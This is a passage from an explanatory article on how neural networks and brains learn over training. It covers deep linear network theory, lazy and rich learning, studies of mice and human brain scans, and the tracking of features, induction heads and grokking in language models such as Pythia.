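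The waiting periods occur near saddle points, where the average weight change is zero but a small push in the right direction grows. The rate 2a(s − a) is zero when a = 0 and when a = s. With two modes, the network lingers near the saddle point at (0, 0), moves close to a second one at (2, 0), and ends at (2, 1).

### Broad distinctions before fine ones

Broad distinctions usually come first because they involve more items and more properties, which makes their modes stronger. Suppose an item scores +1 for a property it has, −1 for one it lacks, and 0 for one that is irrelevant to it. Moving and having roots each divide all four items into animals and plants. Together they contribute eight entries of size 1 to one mode, whose strength is √8, or 2.83. Flying separates only the canary from the salmon, so its mode has two entries of size 1 and a strength of √2, or 1.41. The ratio is 2 to 1,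 as in the worked example. Saxe and colleagues proved that broader distinctions always have stronger modes when the items' properties mutate at random along the branches of an evolutionary tree.

In the hidden layer, an item's coordinate along a mode is √a times its position in that mode. In the worked example, the squared distance at 1.5τ is 0.34 between canary and salmon but already 1.51 between canary and oak. These squared distances end at 2 and 3, the same ratio as the 4 and 6 in the first section's table.

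Developmental psychologists had long before described similar patterns in children, who generally tell broad categories apart before narrow ones and whose concepts can reorganise abruptly after long periods of little change. Children also believe things they have never observed, for example that worms have bones. The linear network makes similar errors. Half the animals in the example fly, so a network that classifies the salmon as an animal but does not yet distinguish fish from birds assigns it a value of about one half for "can fly". The value returns to zero once the network learns the finer distinction. Saxe and colleagues proved that a one-layer network never makes such temporary errors.

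The theory also accounts for how children generalise new facts. If the network learns that item i has a new property by changing only its output weights, it predicts the property for item j with strength hᵢᵀhⱼ/‖hᵢ‖². In the worked example, the network extends a new fact about the canary to the salmon with strength 0.60 at 1.5τ and 0 at the end of learning. Older children likewise apply new facts more narrowly than younger ones.

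People learn intermediate-level names such as "bird" more quickly than "animal" or "robin", which seems to contradict the predicted order. Saxe and colleagues reply that naming comes later in childhood than the broad distinctions infants make, and that intermediate categories have the strongest modes if they differ sharply enough from one another. The theory therefore predicts that people learn the strongest distinction first, whether or not it is the broadest. To test this, researchers need to calculate the strengths from the learner's experience before looking at the order of learning. Otherwise they could fit the theory to almost any order.

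### Correlated inputs and nonlinear networks

The assumption about inputs matters when researchers apply the theory to perception. Pictures of two birds resemble each other before any learning, so Σˣ does not drop out. A one-layer network then also learns in a definite order. If its inputs vary four times as much in one direction as in another, it has half learned the first at 0.17τ and the second at 0.69τ. The order of learning alone is therefore weak evidence that a brain learns through several layers. A slow start followed by a rapid rise is better evidence, because a one-layer network always learns fastest at the beginning.

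Linearity is a more serious restriction. No linear network can solve a task in which the context determines which feature matters, and Saxe and colleagues say that their model covers only a small part of semantic knowledge. *When Representations Align* (van Rossem and Saxe, 2024) addresses nonlinear networks by modelling how the representations of just two inputs move together or apart, assuming only that the network is flexible and computes smooth functions. With two fitted constants, the equations matched the learning curves of 20-layer networks with various architectures. Small starting weights produced a plateau and then a rapid change, while larger ones produced immediate change. The approximation failed when the weights were very large. The equations also described reasonably well how the representations of two images changed during training on handwritten digits. These results support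 the S-shaped curve beyond linear networks, but they do not show that mode strengths set the order of learning there. Van Rossem and Saxe note that there is no precise mathematical connection between linear and nonlinear learning.

### Lazy and rich learning

The S-shaped curve also depends on a small a₀. Networks that start with large weights can learn a task while their hidden representations hardly change, which researchers call lazy learning. In rich learning, the hidden representations change to suit the task.

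Width helps determine which kind of learning occurs. Suppose N hidden units feed one output, every weight has a size of about 1, and the output is the sum of the units' contributions divided by √N. Gradient descent can then raise the output by 1 by changing each upper weight by about 1/√N, which is 10 percent with 100 units and 1 percent with 10,000. The lower weights also change only slightly, so the hidden patterns in a very wide network barely change. If the output is divided by √N again, each weight has to change by about its own size, and learning is rich at any width.

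The size of the starting weights has a similar effect. If all the weights are ten times larger, each needs to change only a tenth as much to produce a given change in output, which is a hundredth as much relative to its size. The balance between layers matters too. According to *Get rich quick* (2024), linear networks tend to learn richly when the layers start at similar scales and lazily when they do not, but unbalanced nonlinear networks can do either. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) gives exact solutions for linear networks whose two layers start at different scales. A network can also switch between lazy and rich learning during training. A late shift from lazy to rich is one explanation of grokking, in which a network begins to generalise long after fitting its training data.

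It is less clear what a brain's starting weights would be. Farrell, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023), in *From lazy to rich to exclusive task representations in neural networks*, suggest that weak or absent connections at the start of development could resemble small starting weights, while an adult learning a new task may resemble a network with large ones. They also point out that one layer or brain area can be lazy while another is rich. Researchers can look for the following differences in neural recordings.

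| | Lazy learning | Rich learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distances between stimuli | Stay close to their starting values, which usually resemble distances between the inputs | Come to reflect the task |
| Features the task does not need | Remain easy to decode | Become weaker |
| Dimensionality | High | Low |
| Course of the error | Falls at once | Plateaus, then drops |
| A decoder trained on activity from before learning | Can already solve the task | Often cannot |

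Saxe and colleagues derived a more exact prediction for networks that solve a task with the smallest possible weights. In these networks, the matrix of similarities between the outputs is the square of the corresponding matrix for the hidden layer. Two distinctions with strengths of 2 and 1 in neural activity should therefore have strengths of 4 and 1 in behaviour. Networks come close to this kind of solution when their starting weights are small, but not when they are large. Braun and colleagues found that RSA is reliable for solutions of this kind.

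### Rich learning in human brain scans

*Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks* (Flesch, Juechems and colleagues, 2022) compared both kinds of learning with human brain activity. Participants decided whether to plant trees that varied across five levels of leafiness and five of branchiness. Leafiness determined whether a tree would grow in one garden, and branchiness determined whether it would grow in the other. A coloured frame showed which garden it was. Participants had to learn the rules from rewards and penalties over 900 training trials. Their accuracy rose from 64 percent in a test before the main training to 88 percent in the scanner.

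For comparison, the team trained networks with 100 hidden units on a simpler version of the task, in which the relevant feature was a blob's horizontal position in one context and its vertical position in the other. They varied the scale of the starting weights from 0.01 to 3 and trained 30 networks at each setting. The lazy networks learned up to ten times faster, and their hidden layers kept the whole grid of positions in both contexts. The rich networks compressed the irrelevant feature, represented the two relevant features along perpendicular directions, and were less sensitive to noise in the input.

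The rich networks did this by switching units off. Context input that excited a hidden unit in one task tended to inhibit it in the other, and a unit's output was zero whenever its total input was negative. As a result, up to about 60 percent of units were active in only one task, and these units mainly carried the feature relevant to that task. Accuracy fell to about 70 percent when the team disabled them, but did not fall when the team disabled the units that responded in both tasks.

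Scans of 31 people fitted the rich pattern in parts of the frontal and parietal cortex and in the mid-cingulate cortex. In those regions, a decoder could reliably read a feature only when it was relevant. Early visual cortex carried both features in both contexts. People whose activity matched the perpendicular pattern more closely also kept the two rules apart better in their choices (rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.38 across the three regions).

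The evidence on dimensionality was less clear. Capturing 95 percent of the variance took 15 to 19 dimensions in the three regions but only 9 in early visual cortex, the opposite of what rich learning would suggest. Flesch and colleagues answer that two dimensions were enough to reproduce the match with the perpendicular pattern. They also reanalysed neurons recorded from two monkeys doing a similar task. One monkey's neurons showed the pattern clearly, but the other's mostly encoded a single feature. Flesch and colleagues later corrected the figures for this analysis because they had swapped the colour and motion labels.

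The team scanned people only after training, so the results cannot show whether the representations followed the predicted course during learning. The final pattern is also not enough to infer the starting weights, because networks that began in the lazy regime also ended with the rich pattern when the team added a penalty on large weights. The grid in early visual cortex could mean that this area learned in the lazy regime or that it did not learn the task at all.

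### How the learning rule changes the course

All these predictions assume gradient descent, which few neuroscientists expect a brain to follow exactly. The rule for the lower weights contains W₂ᵀ, so each lower synapse would need information about the strengths of the synapses above it. Cao, Summerfield and Saxe (2020), in *Characterizing emergent representations in a space of candidate learning rules*, examined which predictions hold under other rules. They trained a linear network on 15 properties of eight plants and animals, varying the strength of feedback from the output to the hidden layer and the amount of Hebbian learning. The feedback could be excitatory or inhibitory, and the Hebbian learning could be negative, which weakened connections between co-active units. Without Hebbian learning, the rule approaches gradient descent as the feedback approaches zero.

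Many of the rules reduced the error to zero, but only those in a region around gradient descent learned broad distinctions well before fine ones, passed through several stages and temporarily made false predictions. With strong inhibitory feedback, the network learned all but the finest distinctions at about the same time. With strong Hebbian learning, it improved quickly, like a one-layer network, but its hidden layer never reflected the hierarchy of plants and animals. Strong excitatory feedback made the final hidden layer emphasise differences within pairs such as oak and pine.

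These differences may not identify a brain's learning rule if the inputs are themselves hierarchical. Each item in these simulations had its own input unit, so the inputs contained no hierarchy that Hebbian learning could pick up. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that Hebbian learning might also proceed from broad to fine with hierarchical inputs, as natural images often are.

Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022), in *The Influence of Learning Rule on Representation Dynamics in Wide Neural Networks*, studied learning rules that do not need W₂ᵀ. In feedback alignment, fixed weights carry the error backwards, and these may be random or partly correlated with the starting forward weights. In the lazy limit, a closer match between the two sets of weights improves representation learning, because the earlier layers contribute in proportion to the correlation. In the rich regime, however, they found that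 representations changed more when the two sets of weights matched less at first. In a test with ten random inputs, feedback alignment started with the poorest match to the task of all the rules but ended with a better one than gradient descent. A Hebbian rule weighted by the size of the error did most of its useful learning in the last layer.

### Predicting behaviour from a few numbers

In the linear network, the values of a for each mode are enough to predict the error at any moment, however many weights there are. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025) propose looking in brains for such quantities, which they call summary statistics of learning. They require that these statistics be few compared with the number of neurons and sufficient to predict performance throughout learning.

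The simplest example is a perceptron, which answers yes or no according to the sign of a weighted sum of D inputs, with weights w. If the inputs are random and another perceptron, with weights w*, determines the right answers, performance depends only on Q = w·w/D and R = w·w*/D. When w*·w*/D = 1, the error rate on new inputs is arccos(R/√Q)/π. With Q = 1, it is 33 percent when R = 0.5 and 14 percent when R = 0.9. When D is large, the current values of Q and R also determine their next values, so learning can be predicted without tracking individual weights. For a network with five hidden units and 1,000 inputs that learns from a network with three hidden units, 45 numbers replace 5,005 weights.

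In wide, deep networks, the summary statistics include the similarity matrix Φ for each layer, the quantity on which RSA and CKA rely. But Φ is not sufficient. The output f for an input x changes as

df(x)/dt = −E Σ G(x, x′) Φ(x, x′) ∂L/∂f(x′),

where L is the loss, the sum runs over layers and E averages over the training inputs x′. G compares how strongly the hidden units affect the output for the two inputs, so it depends on the weights above the layer. Under a rule other than gradient descent, a related matrix takes its place. Two animals could therefore have identical similarity matrices today and perform differently tomorrow. Researchers do not yet have a reliable way to estimate G from neural recordings, and the proposal still lacks a test on an animal's full course of learning.

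### Individual mice and a deep linear model

*Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories* (Liebana, Laffere and colleagues, 2025) followed mice learning a visual task from the first day. A mouse saw a striped pattern on the left or right of a screen and received a drop of water for turning a wheel to bring the pattern to the centre. On some trials no pattern appeared and the experimenters rewarded choices at random. The task stayed the same throughout. Of 40 mice, 30 reached 70 percent accuracy, after a median of 19 days and 3,376 trials.

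In the first days the mice ignored the position of the pattern, and many began to favour one side. This early bias predicted their strategy weeks later. Mice that had favoured the right tended to learn "turn right if the pattern is on the right, otherwise turn left", and those that had favoured the left tended to learn the mirror-image rule. Others learned to respond to both patterns. All these strategies gave similar accuracy, because a pattern that is missing from one side is always on the other.

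The team also measured dopamine, a chemical signal involved in learning from reward, in the dorsolateral striatum, a region that helps select actions. Mice developed a dopamine response to a pattern on the screen only if they used that pattern to choose. A mouse with the right-sided strategy showed a strong response to right patterns and little to left ones, even on days when it was equally accurate on both. The first responses appeared as mice began to react faster to the patterns, before their choices improved.

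Two experiments tested whether this dopamine affects learning. In the first, the team suppressed dopamine release in five mice throughout training, and the mice stayed at about 50 percent accuracy. In the second, the team triggered dopamine release after wrong choices in five trained mice with one-sided strategies. This changed a mouse's later choices only for the pattern it already used, while extra water after wrong choices changed its choices more generally.

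Their model is a linear network with two layers of weights. Its inputs are the left pattern, the right pattern and a constant input for everything that stays the same between trials, and its outputs are the expected rewards for turning left and right. Like the network of Saxe and colleagues, it moves from one saddle point to another, but chance differences early on determine which ones it visits. If the model happens to favour turning right, it first links the constant input to turning right. It then gets feedback mostly on right turns, and learns to use the right pattern to predict when they are rewarded. Next, its expected reward for turning right without the right pattern falls, and it begins to turn left when that pattern is absent. By this stage it makes few errors, so little error remains to drive it towards using the left pattern. Simulations that failed to learn stayed near the early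 saddle points. A one-layer version did not produce the one-sided strategies or the initial plateau in accuracy.

The model's success depends on several choices. The team fitted its starting weights to the data, at about 1 for the constant input and about 0.05 for the patterns, which favours learning a bias first. A fully connected version did not reproduce the results. To match the effect of triggered dopamine, the team multiplied the learning rate on wrong trials by 1,000. The team also inferred depth from behaviour and dopamine, because it did not record the cortical neurons that the hidden layer represents.

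The mice may also have differed from the start. Pan-Vazquez, Sanchez Araujo and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories*, attribute individual differences in learning to visual responses that some dopamine neurons had before training. Liebana and colleagues recorded dopamine in two striatal regions and found no responses to the patterns in either during the first days. They suggest that their patterns may not have been noticeable enough to cause any.

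## Following individual features and circuits as they form

The theory of linear networks predicts the order in which a network learns distinctions that researchers have listed beforehand. No such list exists for a language model. Researchers first have to find out what its activity encodes, and then recognise the same feature or circuit at a later checkpoint, when every weight may have changed. A feature is a direction in activity space that responds to one recognisable property of the input, such as a plural noun. A circuit is a set of components, such as several attention heads, that carry out a task together.

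### Retrained and frozen decoders

Researchers who already know which property they want to follow can train a decoder for it, then either keep using that decoder or train a new one at each checkpoint. The choice matters if the code rotates. Suppose the later four-item code rotates by 90 degrees in the plane of units 1 and 2, so that the canary changes from (1, 1, 0) to (1, −1, 0) and the salmon from (1, −1, 0) to (−1, −1, 0). An old decoder that relied on the sign of unit 2 now labels both "salmon", as if the code no longer distinguished them, while a new decoder separates them by the sign of unit 1.

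A retrained decoder can lead to the opposite error, making the distinction seem unchanged even if later layers can no longer use it. It can also make a feature seem to form earlier than it does, because decoders pick up information that the network does not use. The untrained network is again a useful control.

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, found that most features in the language model Pythia-160M turned sharply around step 1,000, to nearly right angles from their earlier directions, and rotated more slowly after that. A decoder frozen at step 500 would therefore probably fail by step 2,000, but one trained soon after the turn could keep some of its accuracy until the end of training.

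### Matching separate sparse autoencoders

Decoders can find only the properties that researchers thought to look for, but a sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a small network that rewrites each activity pattern as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Its first half computes how active each feature is. Its second half stores a direction for each feature and adds these directions together, weighting each by its feature's activity.

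If researchers train a separate autoencoder at each checkpoint, the dictionaries have no common numbering, so feature 12 in one has nothing to do with feature 12 in the next. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, match features by what activates them. They run the same 20,000 tokens through both checkpoints and compute r(u, v), the correlation across tokens between the activity of earlier feature u and later feature v. An algorithm then picks the one-to-one pairing with the largest total,

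M* = arg max Σ r(u, v), summed over the pairs (u, v) in M.

They accept a pair only if r is at least 0.5. A matched feature counts as stable, an unmatched later feature as born and an unmatched earlier feature as dead. Suppose there are two features at each checkpoint, with these correlations:

| | Later feature C | Later feature D |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier feature A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Earlier feature B | 0.7 | 0.1 |

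Pairing A with C uses the highest single correlation but leaves B paired with D at a correlation of 0.1. The total is 1.0, and one feature is counted as persisting, one as disappearing and one as new. Pairing A with D and B with C gives a total of 1.5, and both features are counted as persisting.

Many apparent births and deaths of features are artifacts of the autoencoders. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists two relevant problems with autoencoders, which are that different random seeds give different features and that one feature can split into several. A broad feature that splits into narrow ones may match none of them well enough, which looks like one death and several births. Researchers can estimate the size of this error by training two autoencoders with different seeds on the same checkpoint and matching their features. Any births and deaths they find are false because the network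 is the same. Cut-offs add more false births and deaths. Stecher and colleagues count a feature as alive if it is active on at least 0.5 percent of the tokens, so a feature that goes from 110 tokens to 90 is no longer counted.

A feature can also seem to persist when it hasn't, because small changes add up over a chain of matches. If the activity of the first feature in a chain correlates at 0.5 with that of the second, and the second's at 0.5 with the third's, the correlation between the first and the third can be as low as −0.5.

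### Crosscoders

A crosscoder avoids matching by training one autoencoder on several checkpoints at once. Let x_c be the activity that an input evokes at checkpoint c. In the basic design, the crosscoder computes a single list of feature activities f from all the checkpoints together and then reconstructs each checkpoint separately:

f = ReLU(Σ_c E_c x_c + b) and x̂_c = D_c f + b_c.

ReLU turns negative values into zero, E_c and D_c are tables of weights, and b and b_c are constants. Column i of D_c, written D_c,i, is the direction of feature i at checkpoint c. Training minimises

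Σ_c ‖x_c − x̂_c‖² + λ Σ_c Σ_i f_i ‖D_c,i‖,

where λ sets the balance between accurate reconstruction and the use of few features. The second term charges for every active feature in proportion to the length of its direction at each checkpoint. If a feature does not help to reconstruct a checkpoint, training shrinks its direction there towards zero. Lengths of 0, 0, 0.6 and 1 at four successive checkpoints would mean that the feature began to form between the second and the third.

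To check that the length of a feature's direction measures how strongly the feature is present, Ge and colleagues trained decoders at each checkpoint to predict when each feature was active. The decoder's error tended to be smaller when the direction was longer, with an average correlation of −0.87. Because the crosscoder supplied the labels, this test does not show that the features are the right ones.

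Because checkpoints share the activities f, a crosscoder cannot show one feature gradually changing what it responds to. It can combine the old and new versions in one feature, which then seems to persist, or split them between two, so that one seems to disappear and the other to form. Ge and colleagues found such splits, mainly among features that are active very often. In Pythia-160M, several features responded to long stretches of repeated text, each during a different period of training. After step 2,000, almost exactly one of them was present at any time. There were three of these features with a dictionary of 6,144 features and eight with a dictionary of 98,304, so the number that seemed to form during training depended on the size of the dictionary.

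| Method | False birth or death | False persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder retrained at each checkpoint | Birth dated too early, if the decoder extracts something the network does not use | The direction has changed and later layers can no longer read it |
| Frozen decoder | Death, when the code has only rotated | The decoder relies on something that merely accompanies the property |
| Separate autoencoders, matched | Different seeds, splitting, cut-offs | Small changes add up over a chain of matches |
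| Crosscoder | One feature divided over time | Shared activities hide a change in what the feature responds to |

### Induction heads

Researchers have followed induction heads through training more closely than any other circuit. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied these attention heads, which continue a pattern from earlier in the same text, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. If token B followed token A earlier, an induction head makes B more likely when A appears again.

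Their example is the opening of *Harry Potter*, where "The Dursleys" consists of the four tokens "The", "D", "urs" and "leys". At every position, a head in a lower layer adds information about the preceding token, so the position of "leys" carries the information "preceded by urs". When "urs" appears again later, the induction head in a higher layer attends to positions marked "preceded by urs", finds "leys" and raises its probability. This works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training.

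Olsson and colleagues looked for induction heads by giving models random sequences of tokens, repeated once. Because the tokens were random, the models could not rely on memorised phrases. A head's prefix-matching score measures how much it attends to the token that followed the current one the first time. Olsson and colleagues also measured in-context learning as how much lower the loss is on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th.

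In models with at least two layers, both measures rose in the same window, between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. The in-context learning score rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats and stayed there. (Nats are the natural units of loss, and a score of 0.4 means giving the correct token about 1.5 times the probability.) The loss curve had a bump in this window. Predictions of "leys" in repeated "Dursleys" improved sharply, but the prediction of "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter" got worse, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. One-layer models, which cannot combine two heads in this way, developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning.

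Two interventions support a causal link between induction heads and in-context learning. In the first, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each head could match on a mixture of the current and the preceding token, which makes the lower head unnecessary. One-layer models then did acquire in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier. In the second, they removed the induction heads from small attention-only models, which eliminated almost all in-context learning. For large models, the evidence was only correlational and came from about 15 checkpoints. Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that something else, such as a general ability to combine layers, might produce both changes. A constant score after the window does not prove that the mechanism behind it stayed the same.

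Later work confirmed the link in controlled settings. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), the accuracy of small transformers on a labelling task stayed at about 50 percent, then rose suddenly to 99.99 percent as induction heads formed. Cutting the direct connection from the first-layer heads to the output lowered accuracy by only 0.01 points, so the second-layer heads were producing the answers.

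The timing varies more than the window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens suggests. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified transformer learning a minimal task. They found that the time until the induction head formed grew with the square of the length of the text, so doubling the length made it take about four times as long. They also proved that the weights stay within a 19-dimensional part of the space of possible weights. In experiments, only three of those dimensions accounted for the formation of the induction head.

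### Stable circuits with changing parts

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed whole circuits through the training checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. One task was to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". To find the circuit, they searched for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80 percent of the model's performance when they replaced the activity on all other connections with activity from an altered sentence.

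In most models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens, or about step 1,000. Heads that copy the correct name appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, as or just before performance on the task improved. Beyond a certain size, larger models did not learn these tasks faster, perhaps because the necessary heads formed no earlier.

Individual heads did not keep their roles. In Pythia-160M, one head began copying names after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion. Another head, which continued sequences such as "Thursday, Friday", stopped doing so near the end of training, just as a head in a higher layer began to. Performance stayed stable throughout. A researcher who followed only the first head would have wrongly reported that the model had lost an ability.

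The team then tested whether the model's method had changed along with the heads. At the end of training, the model solves the John and Mary task in three steps. Some heads detect the repeated name, others use this information to direct attention away from it, and the last group copies the remaining name or makes the repeated one less likely. For each step, the team disabled the heads responsible and measured the effect as a share of the effect of disabling everything that could have contributed at that point. The share was generally above 50 percent, and above 70 percent for the last step, and it did not shift dramatically once the circuit had formed.

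A ratio of 50 percent means that other mechanisms could also be involved, and these could have changed unnoticed. The tasks were also simple enough for small models, and all the models came from one family. Tigges and colleagues expect that results may differ on harder tasks, which allow more solutions.

### From word pieces to grammar

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used crosscoders to identify which features matter for grammar at different stages of training. They studied Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM, each with about a billion weights. For each model, they chose checkpoints around large changes in accuracy or activity and trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on the middle layer. Pythia's accuracy on subject–verb agreement rose from about 50 percent to over 90 percent between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, so their main comparison used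 checkpoints at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens.

A feature can be present without affecting the task, so they also estimated each feature's effect on it. Let m = log p(wrong verb) − log p(right verb). A feature's indirect effect, IE, is the change in m when the feature's activity is set to zero. Its relative indirect effect at checkpoint c is |IE_c| / Σ|IE|, where the sum is over the checkpoints compared. The table shows the relative indirect effects of four features in Pythia.

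| The feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| "man", including in "manned" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |

Early on, the important features mostly detected particular word pieces, and later ones detected grammatical classes. New features of this kind kept gaining influence after accuracy had levelled off. In BLOOM, many early features worked in a single language, while later ones responded to the same construction in several. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features with the other languages, and many of those that Hindi shared were related to punctuation.

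The last row of the table shows why a feature's importance and its existence need to be measured separately. The "man" feature had almost no effect at 4 billion tokens, but it may still have been present. Because the shares are based on absolute values, a feature that helped at one checkpoint and did equal harm at another would get the same share at both. Bayazit and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients rather than by removing each feature in turn. They also labelled the features by hand and found early ones harder to interpret, which could exaggerate the contrast between early and late features.

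Ge and colleagues covered training more densely. For each of two Pythia models (160 million and 6.9 billion weights), they trained one crosscoder on 32 checkpoints, which they did not select for a particular task. Some features were present in the random starting network, dropped and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. Most others began to form around step 1,000. Before that, the models mainly learned how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow which, and this accounted for nearly all of the early fall in loss. Bayazit and colleagues' checkpoints at 1 and 4 billion tokens correspond to about steps 500 and 2,000, before and after most features began to form.

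In both studies, more abstract features tend to come later, but the tendency is modest. Ge and colleagues had a language model rate the complexity of 100 features from 1 to 5. The ratings correlated at 0.31 with the time at which a feature was strongest, so timing accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in complexity.

Their results on specific tasks are more informative. In "The teachers near the desk are", the verb must agree with "teachers", not "desk". Features for plural nouns formed first, and features marking the end of the phrase between subject and verb formed later. Removing a few dozen of the most influential features was enough to disrupt agreement. For the John and Mary task, removing the top features also greatly impaired performance, but keeping only those features did not restore it.

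Ge and colleagues also found features that respond to repeated patterns, as induction heads do. In the larger model, these formed mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000, long after Tigges and colleagues found induction heads forming in Pythia. The two results are compatible if the heads learn the general operation early and the model keeps developing features for particular kinds of repetition. The measured timing of induction therefore depends on whether researchers track attention or features.

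### Fifty persistent features

Stecher and colleagues found that a small group of features formed early and lasted. They trained autoencoders on four layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M at seven checkpoints (steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000) and matched features by the rule given above. They call a feature a persistent carrier if it is stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. The smaller model had 51 carriers and the larger had 49. Of these, 37 and 29 respectively were already present at step 1,000, less than 1 percent of the way through training.

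Other features also last. Among the roughly 800 features with the most varied activity at step 1,000 in the smaller model, 43 percent (over 300) survived to the end. The carriers seem to have also met a condition mentioned in an appendix, that a feature be broad enough to cover the activity of many narrower ones.

Stecher and colleagues then removed groups of features from all four layers at once and measured the rise in loss. The comparison groups were broad features that did not persist and narrow features that were active equally often.

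| Features removed | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent carriers | 0.90 nats (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 nats (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Broad, not persistent | 0.57 nats (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 nats (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Narrow | −0.01 nats (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 nats (0.23 to 0.26) |

A rise of 0.90 nats means that the correct token's probability falls to about 40 percent of its former value on average. The 95 percent intervals for persistent and non-persistent broad features overlap in the smaller model, so most of the evidence that persistence itself matters comes from the larger one. In the larger model, surprisingly, removing narrow features did more damage than removing broad features that had not persisted.

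The carriers also encode less interesting properties than their name suggests. In Pythia-160M, 19 of them had no clear meaning or responded to text such as broken characters and fragments of Chinese, Japanese or Korean. Removing these 19 increased the loss by 0.91 nats, though the interval ran from 0.06 to 2.55. Removing the other 32, which responded to recognisable properties such as word endings and connectives, increased it by 0.001 nats. Almost all the damage therefore came from removing features that help handle text encoding, or artefacts of the autoencoders.

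The definition of a carrier partly guarantees that carriers appear early. A feature that first appears at step 80,000 can be present in at most three checkpoints, so it can never qualify. Stecher and colleagues report that stricter thresholds strengthen the result, since every feature that is stable in all six checkpoints was present at step 1,000, but this is true by definition. The same problem affects their finding that what a feature responds to settles long before its direction does, because they selected carriers for stable activity and did not require stable directions. The slow settling of directions is better supported, because Ge and colleagues also found it with a different method. Putting the carriers' directions from step 1,000 back into the finished Pythia-160M raised its loss by 0.96 nats, about as much as removing the carriers altogether.

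The autoencoders were trained on at most a few hundred thousand activity patterns, compared with 800 million tokens for the crosscoders of Ge and colleagues. The number of carriers varied by at most 12 percent across runs with different seeds, but the runs may not have found the same features. The method failed completely in the last layer of Pythia-160M, and ten times more training did not help. The study had no checkpoints between steps 0 and 1,000 and covered only two small models, so it does not show how the early features formed or whether larger models have them.

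A simple classifier could weakly predict, from a feature's activity at step 1,000, whether the feature would become a carrier. It ranked a future carrier above another feature about 80 percent of the time, but only four of the 37 features it ranked highest in Pythia-160M became carriers.

### Readable information and the model's answers

A feature may be readable well before the model's answers reflect it. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) tested this on six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion weights, at eight checkpoints from step 1,000 to the end of training. It used four kinds of task, including some with distracting cues and some where the right answer differed from what the model would normally predict. Before the analysis, Xun checked whether each checkpoint file had different weights and found that a public copy of Pythia-2.8B had identical weights under different checkpoint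 labels. This check is worth running on any public checkpoints, because duplicated weights would look like a period without change.

Xun trained a new decoder at each checkpoint to read the relevant information from the model's activity. Each decoder's score was the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The decoders scored at least 0.99 in every model from step 1,000 onwards. The 12-billion-weight model's own answers, scored the same way, started at 0.52 and passed 0.9 only at the last checkpoint. The 1-billion-weight model's answers levelled off near 0.71.

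To test whether the information influenced the output, Xun added the decoder's direction to the model's activity and compared the effect on its answers with that of adding random directions of the same length. The effects did not clearly differ in 43 of 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. In four, all within the first 2,000 steps, the change pushed answers the wrong way. Only one combination, the largest model at step 8,000, showed a significant effect in the right direction, and that effect was gone by step 16,000. Chance alone would produce about two significant results among 48.

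The lag between what a decoder can read and what the model answers is clear for these tasks. Steering along this direction still did not work at the end of training, so the evidence does not show that the information becomes causal later, as the paper's subtitle suggests. The results did not settle either of Xun's two preregistered hypotheses about how the timing depends on model size and training. The study also did not test the network at step 0, so some of the information may have been readable before training. In the two largest models, the measurement noise was greater than the largest effect in the study.

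A network also may not use the direction from which a property is easiest to read. Ge and colleagues disrupted subject–verb agreement in Pythia-160M by removing a few dozen features chosen for their estimated effect on the answer. Xun studied the same model but chose directions by how well a property could be read from them, changed one at a time, and found no effect at any checkpoint. The tasks differed, so this is not a direct comparison, but it suggests choosing features by their effect on the output when the aim is to find when a model begins to use what it has learned.

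## Sudden transitions and progress hidden from performance

In the models that Olsson and colleagues studied, in-context learning improved within a short window of training. A jump like this may come from a sudden change in the network, from the scoring rule, or from a mechanism that formed gradually before it affected the answers. A network or an animal may also keep learning while its score stays the same.

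### Grokking

The best-known jump of this kind is grokking, or delayed generalisation. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported it in *Grokking*. They trained small transformers to fill in tables of operations such as division modulo 97, where numbers wrap round to 0 after 96. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, so the network could learn how the numbers relate only from the training equations.

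Trained on half of the table, the network answered nearly all its training equations correctly within 1,000 steps. It made very little progress on the other equations until step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to master them. Its accuracy on those equations therefore rose over much of the run, and the rise looks steep partly because the graph has a logarithmic time axis.

Less training data meant a longer delay. When the network learned to combine permutations from 25 to 30 percent of the table, removing one more percent lengthened the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 percent. With much larger training sets, accuracy on the training equations and on new ones rose together. For some operations, the network did not generalise within the available training time, even when it trained on 95 percent of the table.

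### The algorithm behind the jump

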